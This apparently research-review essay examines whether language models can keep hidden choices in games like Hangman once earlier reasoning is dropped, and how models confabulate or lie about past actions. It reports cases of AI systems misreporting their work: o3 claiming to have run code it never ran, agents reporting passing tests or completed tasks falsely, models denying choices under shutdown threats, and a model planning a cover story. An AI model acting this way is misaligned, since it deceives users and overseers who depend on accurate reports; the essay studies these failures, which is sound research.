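1. Public underdetermination means that at least two words fit the transcript, here "cake" and "game".
2. The player can ask a question to which the two words require different replies, such as whether there is a K.
3. If the secret is "cake", consistency requires the agent to fill in the K every time. If it is "game", the agent must report a miss every time.
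4. The transcript and the question are the same in both cases, so the distribution π is the same too.
5. One distribution can't produce both replies with certainty, so the agent must fail for at least one of the words.

Answering at random doesn't help. If the agent fills in the K with probability *p*, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p* when the secret is "cake" and with probability at least *p* when it is "game". These probabilities add up to at least 1, so for one of the two words the agent is wrong at least half the time.

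### Ways around the proof

The definitions leave a loophole, though this is analysis rather than one of the paper's findings. An agent that picks "cake" in every game would meet both requirements without storing anything. It always fills in the K, so its replies are always consistent with one fixed secret, and "game" still fits the transcript until the player guesses K.

The proof doesn't cover this agent because step 3 compares a game in which the secret is "cake" with one in which it is "game", and this agent never plays the second game. The result therefore applies only if the same transcript could have gone with either word. An agent could even use a different word in each game if it derived the word by a fixed rule from something that stays in the transcript, such as the player's first message. It would then recompute the word at every turn instead of remembering it. But anyone who knows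 the rule, or has a copy of the agent, could recompute the word too.

Another option is to write the choice down in a form the player can't read. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, suggested recording it either in a hidden monologue or in code in the visible conversation. Whether the code solves the problem depends on what counts as keeping a secret. An abstract of *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* on the website of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, described a conflict between "secrecy and consistency". A coded word can provide both, since it can stay secret from an ordinary player while the agent reads it back at every turn. The fuller version of the paper instead refers to keeping the secret unresolved in the transcript, which a coded word does not do.

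An agent can also improvise. If it checks each reply against the whole transcript and always leaves at least one word possible, the finished game will contain no contradictions, even if the word it reveals at the end is not the one it started with. The result predicts that a model without its earlier reasoning can't reliably keep to a choice that might have been different. Nobody can test that by reading a single transcript, and it doesn't imply that players will catch models in contradictions.

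### Asking different questions at the same point

Shanahan and colleagues described a test using the game Twenty Questions. The model is supposed to think of an object, which the user tries to identify by asking yes-or-no questions. The user then gives up, asks the model to reveal the object, and regenerates the answer. If the model sometimes names a different object that also fits its earlier answers, it had not settled on one beforehand.

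*Forked questioning* extends this idea. The tester copies the conversation at one point and asks a different question in each copy. No copy contains the answers from the others, so the model can't adjust one answer to fit another.

Baldelli and colleagues applied the method to two sizes of gpt-oss and two of Qwen3, with a simple program as the player. After four turns, they forked each Hangman game. In one copy, the program asked the model to reveal its word. In each of five others, it asked whether the word was one particular candidate, either the revealed word or one of four others that fitted the board. To pass, a model had to say yes to the revealed word and no to the rest, without having given the word away earlier.

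They ran 50 games under each condition. In one, the model received only the public messages. In another, it also received all its earlier private reasoning. In a third, it received a page of private notes instead, which a separate call to the model rewrote after each reply. The table gives the percentage of games each model passed for Hangman and for a medical task with the same design.

| Model | Hangman: messages only | Hangman: reasoning kept | Hangman: notes | Medical: messages only | Medical: reasoning kept | Medical: notes |
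|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 2% | 94% | 76% | 2% | 66% | 70% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 12% | 82% | 98% | 26% | 54% | 96% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4% | 94% | 92% | 12% | 16% | 18% |
| Qwen3-235B | 12% | 98% | 100% | 14% | 82% | 56% |

With only the messages, the models did about as well at Hangman as guessing would allow. A model that answered the five questions independently, saying yes to each with probability *p*, would pass with probability *p*(1 − *p*)⁴. This probability peaks at 8.2 percent, or about 4 games in 50, when *p* is one-fifth. The models passed between 1 and 6 games.

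Baldelli and colleagues expected models to score highest with their full reasoning, but gpt-oss-120b did better with notes. The difference may be partly chance. When the researchers repeated the Hangman test on this model, forking the game after two, four, six and eight turns, it scored 94 to 100 percent with its reasoning and 96 to 98 percent with notes. With neither, it scored 8 to 18 percent, so the main result doesn't depend on where they forked the game.

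The notes were usually under 100 tokens long, about a tenth of the length of the accumulated reasoning. One set recorded the secret word "puzzle", the letters guessed so far and the three remaining lives. Having a separate process update the notes also mattered, because a model loses its secret word if it doesn't write it down before the turn ends. Qwen3-32B passed at least 76 percent of Hangman games when the update was automatic, but at most 12 percent when it had to decide for itself whether to update the notes.

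Ordinary memory software did not help with Hangman. The researchers tested four systems that save notes from a conversation and retrieve relevant ones later, and none raised any model above 14 percent. These systems work from the public messages, which never included the secret word. Mem0, for example, recorded that the player wanted to guess the letters H, B and I.

### A patient with a hidden illness

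In the medical task, the model chooses an illness and plays a patient while a medical student asks about symptoms. The student could finish the exercise without realising that the illness has changed. As in Hangman, the researchers forked the conversation and asked about several illnesses that fitted the answers so far.

Qwen3-32B passed only 16 percent of the time even when it kept its reasoning, and 18 percent with notes. Many of its failures were leaks, in which it named the illness in a visible reply. The researchers counted every leak as a failure, even if the model stuck to that illness afterwards, so the low scores aren't good evidence that it forgot the illness. They suspect that training to be open and helpful caused the leaks, but they did not test this.

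Conversely, some passes may not be evidence of memory. With messages only, gpt-oss-120b passed 26 percent of the time, and with Mem0 it passed 50 percent, even though Mem0 had no access to the model's choice. A likely explanation is that the model defaults to one illness, since it very often named sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, when asked to reveal its choice. A model that defaults to sarcoidosis can affirm it and reject the alternatives without having stored anything, like the agent that always picks "cake".

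The models had favourite words in Hangman too. Gpt-oss-120b most often revealed "planet", gpt-oss-20b "python", Qwen3-32B "elephant" and Qwen3-235B "apple". But these preferences were evidently not stable enough to keep the models consistent, perhaps because a favourite word doesn't help once it no longer fits the board.

Apart from leaks, the researchers found three kinds of failure:

- *Over-confirmation*: the model says yes to the revealed word and to at least one other. This was gpt-oss-120b's most common failure at Hangman.
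- *All denial*: the model says no to every candidate, including the word it reveals in another copy. Both gpt-oss models tended to do this in the medical task.
- *State substitution*: the model says no to the revealed word and yes to a different one.

These answers look like lies, but a model with no record of its choice could give any of them without trying to deceive. That explanation doesn't apply when the choice is written down. In *Lying to Win* (Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues, 2026), three models played Twenty Questions and had to include their selected object and their reasoning in every reply. The researchers then copied the full history, including those fields, and asked about a different object in each copy. In the ordinary game, no model denied every object. When the instructions said the model would be shut down if it lost, Qwen3-235B denied every object in 42.0 percent of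 games and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 26.7 percent, while GPT-4o still never did.

Missing information can't explain those denials. But the measure counts only the answers, so it would also include a model that switched to a new object in each copy and truthfully denied having chosen the one it was asked about.

### Did the model choose anything?

Gemini 3 apparently chose "GALAXY" before losing it. A model may also say that it has thought of something without having picked anything. In the same demonstration, for example, GPT-5.1 showed no reasoning before it told the player that it had a word.

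Shanahan and colleagues argued that this is normal for a chatbot playing Twenty Questions. It generates answers that fit all the previous ones, without fixing an object at the start, and each answer narrows the set of possible objects. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026), which describes a classroom version of the game, compares this to the physicist John Archibald Wheeler's "surprise version" of Twenty Questions. In Wheeler's story, the other players secretly agree not to choose a word, and each can give any answer as long as some word fits all the answers so far.

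Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, turned this idea into a numerical test. A model says that it has thought of a number from 1 to 10, and the researchers ask whether it is 1. In separate conversations, they ask whether it is 2, 3 and so on, 200 times for each number. If the model really has one number in mind each time and answers honestly, the proportions of yes answers should add up to 1:

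P(yes to 1) + P(yes to 2) + … + P(yes to 10) = 1

Seven of the 17 models tested never said yes to any number, so their totals were 0. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which reason before answering, also failed, with totals of 0.64 and about 0.2. Later reasoning cannot recover a number from a conversation that contains only a claim to have chosen one.

A total near 1 doesn't prove that a model has made a choice, though, because a fixed preference for one number can produce the same total as a memory would. One version of GPT-4o had a passing total of 1.085, but its total was 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3 and only 0.08 when it was 1 to 20. With less randomness in its answers, it said yes to 7 about 90 percent of the time and almost never to anything but 6 or 7, for a total of 0.985.

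*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) argues that such tests often treat a choice that never existed as one the model forgot. Shkolnikov showed Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run then contained the same text, so the model was in the same state each time and could not have chosen option 3 in one run and option 8 in another. When he later asked which option the model had chosen, its answers were spread across all ten.

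When the text instead gave option 8 as the model's secret choice, the model put about 99.9 percent of its answer probability on option 8. In another version, Shkolnikov let the model pick an option at random and added the pick to the history, and the model then stuck to it in about 99 percent of the copies. These models could therefore keep a secret choice as long as it was somewhere in their input.

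### Working the choice out again

Without a record, a model could still stay consistent if it arrived at the same choice every time. Having the model always pick its most likely next token, a setting called *temperature 0*, does not guarantee this. The same input then normally produces the same answer, but each new question changes the input.

In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked models to secretly select one of ten numbers or objects and answer yes-or-no questions about it at temperature 0. After each turn, they copied the conversation and asked there which one the model had selected. GPT-4o's answer changed at least once in every game, on 43 percent of turns in the number game and 23 percent in the object game. Shkolnikov found similar changes in games where no choice existed, and almost none when the text included one. The changing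 answers are therefore better evidence that GPT-4o made a new choice each time than that it forgot an old one.

However, none of GPT-4o's games contained a visible contradiction. It could give a different secret each time and still answer the player's questions consistently. DeepSeek-V3.1, by contrast, contradicted itself in 81 percent of number games.

Luo and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-14B, to keep naming a secret close to the one it first named. The share of turns on which it changed its stated secret fell from 37 to 14 percent, but every game still contained a contradiction. The model had become better at naming the same secret, but no better at answering questions consistently with it.

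Improvising becomes harder as a game goes on, because each new answer has to fit all the earlier answers. A host with a fixed object only has to compare it with the latest question. Huang and colleagues tested this with up to 250 questions about the size, weight and other properties of a secret object, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. A game ended when no object on their list fit all the answers. GPT-4o-mini failed all 200 games, after an average of 41 questions. GPT-4o completed 13.5 percent of its games, and lasted an average of 75 questions in those it failed.

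The researchers blamed the lack of a stored object, but their checks suggest this was only part of the problem. When they reminded GPT-4o of its object at every step, it completed 21 percent of games. When they also gave it the correct ranking of objects by size, weight and so on, it completed 27.5 percent. Even then, it contradicted itself in most games.

A model can sometimes stay consistent by making a new choice instead of remembering an old one. Huang and colleagues tested models with a magic trick in which the model thinks of four numbers and follows instructions to copy, move and discard them. Early in the trick it sets one number aside, and at the end one number remains. If the model follows the instructions correctly, the two match whatever the starting numbers were. The conversation never included any numbers, and models answering without written reasoning matched them at most 26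 percent of the time. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, succeeded in all 150 attempts and o3-mini in 145. They could have done this by making up any four numbers at the end and working through the instructions.

Much of what a liar leaves unsaid is also a hidden choice. The shop assistant's plan to blame the bulb stays hidden until it mentions the bulb to the customer. If it forgets the plan and blames the switch instead, it contradicts nothing the customer has heard. The original choice matters only if something outside the transcript depends on it, or if someone compares several copies of the conversation.

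### When the reasoning stays

Several leading products now keep earlier reasoning between turns, so the impossibility result doesn't apply to them. A model that wrote "cake" in its reasoning on the first turn can still read it on the fifth. Baldelli and colleagues' Hangman scores of 82 to 98 percent with reasoning kept suggest that this usually works, and newer models may well do better.

The evidence for current products is indirect, because the commercial demonstration used ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude as they were in November 2025, and the forked experiments used open models of about the same age. Keeping the reasoning also helps only if the model wrote its choice there, and a model that reasons briefly or not at all before announcing that it has thought of a word may not have written it. A written choice can also be lost later, through compaction or a change of model.

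## What does a model say about reasoning it can no longer see?

In the Hangman experiment, models that had lost their earlier reasoning still named a secret word when asked. People ask models similar questions in ordinary conversations, such as whether the model checked a figure, how it reached a conclusion or why it said something. The transcript often doesn't contain the answer.

Suppose the shop's assistant says the lamp costs about $6 a year to run. In the next turn, the customer asks whether it used a calculator, and it says yes, though it has no calculator. This looks like a lie if the assistant's earlier reasoning is still in its input and shows that it guessed the figure. But if the reasoning is gone, the assistant may just be describing how people usually arrive at such figures. That would be what psychologists call *confabulation*, a plausible but invented account of one's past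 acts or reasons, given without intent to deceive.

The assistant could also answer correctly without remembering anything. Its input lists the tools it can use, and a calculator isn't among them, so it can infer that it didn't use one. Anyone else with the same text could work this out.

The words alone don't show which of these has happened. Shkolnikov defines deceit as misrepresenting information the system has, with the intent both to mislead someone and to achieve an objective. He imagines a program that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on insider information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time, the program trades and denies it. This looks like a cover-up, but the denial wasn't chosen to hide the trade.

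By this definition, a model can't deceive anyone about an act it has no information about. But it can still deceive people about how much it knows, for instance by saying it remembers using the calculator.

### The lost prime number

The best-known case involves OpenAI's o3. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, tested a version shortly before its release and published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* in April 2025. In these tests, o3 had no tool for running code, but it often said it had run some.

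In one conversation, a user asked o3 for a random prime number and then questioned the answer. o3 said it had checked the number with a Python program and supplied the program's supposed output. The number was divisible by 3. When the user pointed this out, o3 blamed a typing mistake. It then said it had found a real prime but lost it through a clipboard glitch, and couldn't get it back because it had closed the program.

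Transluce then automated the search by having another AI model play the user and try to draw out false claims about actions such as running code. It ran 400 to 2,000 conversations for each model and setting. o3 claimed 71 times to have used a laptop outside the chat. OpenAI's reasoning models falsely claimed to have run code more often than GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which write no private reasoning. Because the simulated user was looking for false claims, the results don't show how often ordinary users would encounter them.

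### Why o3 might have made it up

Transluce suggested that missing reasoning was part of the cause. o3 lost its private reasoning with each new message, so when a user asked how it had found the prime, that reasoning was no longer in its input. The model may have guessed because it had no way to give an accurate report.

This fits the comparison with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which had no private reasoning to lose. But OpenAI also trained its reasoning models differently, so the comparison can't show whether the missing reasoning or the training was responsible.

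The training could produce false claims in several ways. If it rewards only correct final answers, it doesn't discourage a model from misdescribing how it got them. If another AI model does some of the grading, claiming to have checked the answer carefully might raise the score. OpenAI also trained o3 to use tools such as Python, and in a conversation without them the model may have kept writing as if it had them.

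o3 may also have been agreeing with the user. Someone who asks what the program printed has already assumed that there was a program, and models often accept what a user takes for granted.

Or the model may have been playing a human role. It learned to write largely from text by people, who have laptops and clipboards. o3 told one user that it had spent a weekend reading documents, which had taken it 36 seconds. Nobody was likely to believe this, and the model had nothing obvious to gain if they did, so imitation seems a better explanation than strategy.

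The missing reasoning can explain why o3 didn't know what it had done, but not why it chose an answer that its input made unlikely. o3 had no code tool, so it could have inferred that it hadn't run any code. It could also have said that it had no record of how it found the number. The explanation also covers only claims about earlier turns, because a model that says in its first reply that it ran a program still has all the reasoning behind that reply.

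By the time the user asked about the typing mistake, though, o3's input included its own false claim that it had run a program. A model that treats its earlier replies as true would conclude that the program existed and that something had gone wrong with it. Given only that earlier reply, the story about the clipboard could be a reasonable inference.

An experiment could separate these explanations. A researcher would make two copies of a conversation up to the point where the user asks what the model did, and restore the earlier reasoning in only one. Most of the false claims should disappear from the copy with the restored reasoning if missing reasoning is their main cause, but persist if the main cause is training, agreeableness or role-playing.

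Transluce didn't run this test, and nobody else appears to have published it. It would be easy to run now, because developers can choose whether GPT-5.6 receives its reasoning from all turns or only the current one. Li and colleagues deleted earlier reasoning from long sessions with tools, but they measured task completion, not whether the models reported their actions honestly.

### When the written reasons disappear

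The closest published experiment removed reasons that were visible in the transcript. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 15 models compare pairs of AI responses, choose the better one and explain why. In the next turn, the experimenter calmly congratulated the model on preferring the response it had rejected and asked it to elaborate.

Nine of the models accepted the wrong choice in at most 1.5 percent of trials, while the other six accepted it in 4.1 to 33.0 percent. In a pilot test, DeepSeek-V3 first called Response A unhelpful and repetitive. When told that it had preferred A, it praised A for staying focused and clear.

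Wu then repeated the test with only the model's choice in the first turn, such as "B", and no explanation. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5 to 51.7 percent. Three other models also became significantly worse, one improved, and six remained almost perfect. Without the explanation, some models were much more likely to defend a decision they hadn't made, even though the one letter still in the transcript showed that the experimenter was wrong.

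This gives Transluce's hypothesis some support, but agreeableness had a larger and more general effect. In another condition, the experimenter correctly described the model's choice but pressed the model to change its mind. Half of the 13 models in that comparison gave in at least 91.4 percent of the time.

People are also easy to fool in this way. Wu showed 50 volunteers the response they had rejected and asked them to justify choosing it. They failed to notice 91 percent of the swaps. One volunteer praised the substituted text as specific and accurate, though it contained factual errors.

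### When the reasons are still there

Models also give false explanations when they seem to have the true one. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three open models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century. Einstein appeared in more than 99 percent of the ordinary answers. The researchers then planted a note in the model's private reasoning, written as if the model itself had decided to leave him out. The stated reason was hatred of humans in one version and, in a milder one, the misuse of Einstein's name by pseudoscientific groups.

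The notes cut the share of lists containing the expected name or item to between 7 and 44 percent, depending on the model and the version. The researchers then asked the model why it had left the item out, and counted how often it gave the planted reason as its own.

| Model | Admitted the hateful reason | Admitted the milder reason |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.9% | 70.9% |
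| Qwen3-8B | 1.0% | 14.2% |

These percentages seem to include lists that contained the item, where there was no omission to explain. DeepSeek-R1 resisted the notes most often. Counting only the lists that left the item out could raise its rates to as much as about 7 and 63 percent.

Hao and colleagues don't say whether the models still had the planted reasoning in every run when they answered the second question. Qwen3's standard chat template would have removed it. But Qwen3-235B could hardly have guessed the milder reason 70.9 percent of the time, so it probably had the reasoning in most runs. Losing the reasoning would also hide mild and hateful reasons equally, so the gap between the two columns suggests that the models were selective about what they disclosed.

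Two published conversations with DeepSeek-R1 support this. In one, the model's new private reasoning refers back to the earlier decision to exclude Einstein, followed by "But I can't reveal that irrational bias." It then contains a plan for a cover story about which scientists did their most important work later in the century. This fits the definition of a lie much better than that of a confabulation.

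The system prompt may have encouraged the secrecy by telling the model that its reasoning was private and that the user couldn't see it without permission. When the researchers put a similar hateful instruction in the user's message instead, DeepSeek-R1 readily explained that the user had told it to leave the name out. So it could report why it had omitted something, at least when the reason came from the user.

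The planted notes also make these experiments unusually clear, because the researchers knew what had changed the answer. A model's natural reasoning may leave out what influenced it. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Anthropic gave models hints about the answers to questions and checked whether their reasoning mentioned the hints they used. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned them 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Reasoning that omitted a hint was usually longer than reasoning that mentioned one, so the models weren't leaving hints out to be brief. A model with all its earlier reasoning could therefore quote it accurately and still explain its answer wrongly.

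### Asking a model whether it meant what it said

A model might have information about its earlier intentions that isn't written anywhere in its input. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this at Anthropic by putting words in Claude's mouth:

1. Claude received a sentence and a request to say the first word that came to mind.
2. Lindsey replaced its reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread".
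3. In the next turn, Claude had to say whether it had meant that word or said it by accident. It usually answered that it was an accident.
4. Lindsey repeated the conversation, but this time added the pattern of activations that represents "bread" to Claude's processing of the text before the reply. Claude now often accepted the word as intentional.

Lindsey ran the experiment with 50 pairs of sentences and words. The pattern had to be present at the point where an intention to say "bread" would have formed. Adding it only while Claude read the final question had no similar effect. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, showed the strongest effect.

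Claude also made up reasons for the word it now accepted. In one case it confidently gave a plausible explanation. In another it seemed to notice that its explanation was bizarre and withdrew it. The same reply could therefore draw on real information about an apparent intention and make up the reason for it.

In *Emergent introspective awareness in large language models*, a discussion of the study on the forum LessWrong, a reader questioned how a stateless model could consult an earlier intention at all. The old text was still in the model's input. Lindsey changed the activations for that text, and the model drew on them when it answered.

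In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) located some of this information in Llama-3.1-70B, an open model. When asked to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, the model tends to settle on a food before it writes its first word. The researchers forced its answer to begin with "Haggis is". When they asked the model to check its answer, it correctly reported that someone else had written the opening.

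The researchers then replaced the saved keys and values for the user's message with those from a message that asked for a description of haggis. The text of the conversation stayed the same, but the model no longer reported any interference. In tests on five subjects, the model had given the correct verdict a probability of between 56 and 99 percent before the swap. Afterward, the probability was 16 percent for one subject and less than 1 percent for the others. The researchers could also cause the opposite error. When they swapped in a mismatched intention, the model at least sometimes disowned answers it had written freely, in all eight subjects they tried.

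The swap worked even when made after the model had finished its answer, just before it gave its verdict. The model evidently compares the answer with the stored intention only when someone asks.

### Why this doesn't recover lost reasoning

These intentions can survive the deletion of private reasoning. The user's message comes before the reasoning, so deleting the reasoning doesn't change the activations for the message. If the question about returns already inclines the shop's assistant to deny them, that inclination is still available in the next turn.

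A decision the assistant reached while reasoning is different. Suppose it first leaned towards mentioning the eleven returns, then reasoned that they would put the customer off and denied them. Once the reasoning is gone, the activations for the customer's question contain only the first inclination. The assistant might then report its deliberate denial as an accident.

The stored intention is also the same in every conversation with the same opening text, so it can indicate what the model was likely to say, but not which of several possible lines of reasoning it followed. For the same reason, o3 couldn't have used a stored intention to find out how it picked its supposed prime.

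The ability is unreliable even for intentions formed at the right point. In a related experiment, Lindsey added a concept to Claude's activations and asked whether it noticed an unusual thought. At the best settings, Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named the concept about 20 percent of the time, and it never reported one in 100 trials where no concept was added. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues also found no false alarms, and concluded that this ability comes largely from the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant.

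In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment on large open models. The models could often detect that something was wrong without being able to identify it, and they tended to name a common, concrete thing such as an apple. A model asked about its past might similarly be right that something in the transcript is odd but wrong about the cause.

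### Judging by style and success

Outside the laboratory, nobody edits a model's activations, and a model can also use clues in the text to judge whether it wrote something. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted replies that contradicted a model's stable preferences. For example, they gave a model that consistently preferred indie games a reply arguing for blockbusters. When asked directly, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9 to 35 percent of the insertions, depending on where the researchers put them, and never denied writing its own text in this test.

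Claude Opus 4.5 changed course more often than it identified the cause. When the researchers invented a whole earlier reply, it returned to its usual preference in 28 percent of trials while still saying that the invented reply was its own. Models probably noticed more than these figures suggest, because the researchers had turned off reasoning. With stronger prompting, Claude Opus 4.5 detected 95 percent of insertions into its reasoning. But models told only to continue a conversation almost never mentioned a replaced reply.

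The models often relied on superficial clues. Rewriting the inserted reasoning in another model's style made Claude models much more likely to detect it. In records of software repairs, Claude Opus 4.5 pointed to formatting tags that the test software had left in by mistake. Removing the tags changed its judgements substantially.

Gemini and GPT-5.2 were also more likely to say they had done a repair if it had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly everything, including most of its own successful work. An agent that has lost its earlier reasoning may therefore be least reliable when an operator asks who made a mistake, because it could take the failure as evidence that the work wasn't its own.

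## Does a model that lies carry the burden of a human liar?

A human liar has to keep track of what they have said, what is true, what the listener knows or could find out, and which new details fit all of this. How much of this a language model has to do depends on what text it can still read when someone questions it.

Suppose a coding agent maintains the software behind an online shop. In turn 3, the user asks it to fix a rounding error in the refund calculation and run the full test suite, a set of automatic checks that the program still works. The agent fixes the error but skips the tests, reasoning privately that they are slow and that such a small change can't have broken anything. It then replies that it ran the suite and all 212 tests passed. In turn 13, the user asks how long that test run took.

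Skipping the tests may be unusual. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI ran the test suite before their final message in all 288 steps where the author's software could read their tool calls. But agents do make false reports of this kind. In one task from *DecepEval* (2026), an agent had to fix a faulty program under pressure not to pause the work. It reported "All tests passing" and declared the task complete without changing the program. The visible tests did pass, but only because they did not detect the fault.

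In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured something similar on a larger scale. They asked 12 models to review sets of files that fitted in their context windows, then compared each final report with the agent's tool calls. A file counted as covered if the agent had seen a single line unique to it. Even so, agents missed at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs. The agent claimed to have covered everything in 52.8 percent of these incomplete reviews, didn't mention the gap in 27.5 percent, and admitted it in 19.6 percent. The researchers did not question the agents afterwards.

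### One question in four conditions

The table shows what the coding agent has to do in turn 13 if it keeps up its story.

| Condition | What it said | What is true | What the user knows | Which new details fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript and reasoning kept | Reread it | Reread it | Guess | Invent them |
| Reasoning dropped | Reread it | Infer it from the commands it ran | Guess | Invent them without any earlier plan |
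| History compacted after the lie | Rely on the summary | Rely on the summary or look for outside evidence | Guess, with a poorer record than the user's | Invent them without knowing everything they must fit |
| Transcript intact but very long | Find it | Notice that a command is missing | Guess | Invent them and check many scattered statements |

If the transcript and reasoning are both kept, the agent can reread its claim about the 212 tests and its private decision to skip them, so it doesn't have to remember what it said or what was true. It still has to guess what the user knows, because the shop's test server may keep a log that shows no such run. Rereading the conversation doesn't help with that. The agent also has to invent a plausible duration for 212 tests, unless it admits that it never ran them. Once it has written "about four minutes", it can reread that answer too.

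When the reasoning is dropped, the agent still has its exact words but has to work out whether they were true. The transcript contains every command from turn 3, and none starts the tests. The agent could discover the truth by checking, but the user's question gives it no reason to. Agents often seem not to check such records even when they report on work they have just done. In Smyth and colleagues' experiment, agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. Losing an earlier plan for a cover story matters less, because the user never heard it.

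Compaction restores most of the burden that a human liar carries. The summary may record only that the refund fix is done and the tests pass. The agent then no longer has its exact words or the list of commands that would show they were false. It also can't tell whether it already gave the user a duration in turn 5, though the user may still have the whole conversation on screen.

The agent can, however, look for evidence outside the conversation. It could check whether the test software saved a report in turn 3, or run the tests now. If they pass, the program is fine, though the claim about turn 3 is still false. If they fail, the agent may waste time looking for a later change that broke the program, because according to its summary the tests passed after the refund fix.

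When the transcript is intact but very long, the model has to search it for what it said earlier. The best current models would probably find the claim about the 212 tests, given their scores at picking out one of eight similar passages. Establishing the truth is harder, because the agent may have run the same suite many times since turn 3 to check other changes. It could mistake a real run from turn 9, which took 3 minutes and 48 seconds, for the run in question and unintentionally make the lie more convincing by giving that time.

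### When the agent takes its own lie as fact

In every condition except the first, the agent may say "about four minutes" without trying to deceive anyone. It reads that it ran the tests, takes this as true and estimates how long they would have taken. The user hears a consistent story, but the agent is no longer maintaining a lie, because it has no sign that it lied.

A lie can even become easier to keep consistent once the private reasoning and the tool record are gone, because the agent then has only the false version and no truth to suppress.

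The lie can also last longer than the motive for it. The agent lied to avoid a slow test run, but avoiding that run no longer matters by turn 13. If the agent's context no longer contains the reason for the claim, the agent is in the same position as one that honestly misread a log.

No published experiment seems to follow one deliberate false report through this whole sequence, but researchers have seen parts of it. In Huang and colleagues' study of models' own replies, a model repeated a fact it had made up about a novel, and OpenAI's o3 blamed a typing mistake in a program it had never run.

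False records can also exist outside the conversation. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) had agents carry out everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and music apps. One agent had to forward a return label but couldn't read the attachment. It wrote its own text file, gave it the label's filename, emailed it and told the user that it had sent the printable label. In another case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 added songs to a playlist but didn't remove the ones the user wanted removed, then marked the whole job as complete in a to-do app. If the software later compacted the conversation, the file and the to-do entry would still be there, and the agent could mistake either for independent confirmation of its report.

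An agent may also pick up a false claim from another agent. In a second experiment, Smyth and colleagues made some agents delegate much of the review to helper agents and made others do it all themselves. Delegation increased the number of complete reviews. But when a review was still incomplete, agents that had delegated failed to disclose the gap in 83 to 100 percent of runs, depending on the model. Claude models failed to disclose gaps more often when they delegated than when they worked alone. This may be because the main agent receives the helper's report without having seen the work. Anthropic has acknowledged that Claude Opus 5 can pass on helpers' reports without checking them.

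A model can also end up making a false claim while all the relevant text is available to it. In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) simulated a company in which AI agents divided up work on behalf of employees. Two employees, Alice and Carol, had each said in private messages that they would not work with a colleague who had harassed people. Their agents had instructions to keep such things confidential, but the agent running the discussion kept asking for reasons. Of 135 agents that tried to avoid the colleague, 41 made false claims, for example about who was better prepared for a task. Another 66 misled the others by offering a true consideration as if it were the real reason.

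Twenty of the 41 agents first acknowledged in their private reasoning that the claim was false. Before sending it, 18 of these argued the doubt away, and 12 ended up treating the claim as true. Carol's agent, for instance, reasoned that calling her "strong" for a task would contradict the evidence, then concluded that it was "not a lie". In such cases, keeping the reasoning would preserve both the doubt and the argument against it, and the model could accept that argument again on a later turn.

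Telling the agents never to lie on the employee's behalf didn't reduce false claims. With this instruction, 30 of 100 agents made one, compared with 28 without it, and the number that did so without acknowledging it rose from 9 to 16. Taraz and colleagues consider this a small effect, but it may mean that the instruction made agents less likely to write down their doubts, which they then couldn't find when rereading their reasoning.

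### How this differs from human memory

Lying can change what people believe too, but usually less completely. In experiments described in *External and internal influences yield similar memory effects*, people rated how likely certain events were to have happened to them before age ten. About two weeks later, they falsely told an experimenter that an unlikely event had happened, and a week after that they gave honest ratings again. Overall, they thought the events less likely after lying about them, though in two studies 10 to 16 percent of participants moved towards believing the lie. *The Effect of Telling Lies on Belief in the Truth* reports an average change of 1.27 points on an eight-point scale for lies that people had told, and suggests that keeping up a lie might slowly erode belief in the truth.

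In these experiments, lying itself appears to change the person's memory. When the coding agent lies, it only adds a sentence to the transcript. It loses the truth because the software drops reasoning or compacts old turns, which would also have happened after an honest report.

People and agents also lose different information. Denial-induced forgetting mainly affects a person's memory of the interview. According to *Research on the Effects of Lying on Memory*, memory of the event itself suffers only in certain circumstances, such as when the lie demands a lot of emotion or effort. An agent can lose the record of what it said or the record of what it did first. Compaction may remove the claim about the tests and keep the list of commands, or the reverse.

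A human liar can rehearse between interviews, but the coding agent does nothing with its lie between turns 3 and 13 unless it writes about the tests again. If it repeats the claim in turns 6 and 9, the two extra copies in the transcript might help the claim survive a summary. Repetition doesn't improve the agent's recall of the wording, though, because the original stays exact as long as it remains in the context window. A person, by contrast, may soon remember only that there were about 200 tests.

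No one has shown, either, that suppressing the truth strains a model as it can strain a person. The closest evidence is in *Rift* (2026), which reports that residual rank, a measure of internal activity, was higher in two models when they lied than when they told the truth, and higher still when they were instructed to hide the lie. But the instructions to hide the lie were also longer, and the paper warns that residual rank can rise with length. Lying tires people because it leaves them with less capacity for other work, and even an increase that length didn't explain would not show that lying does the same to a model.

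### Questioning models after they have lied

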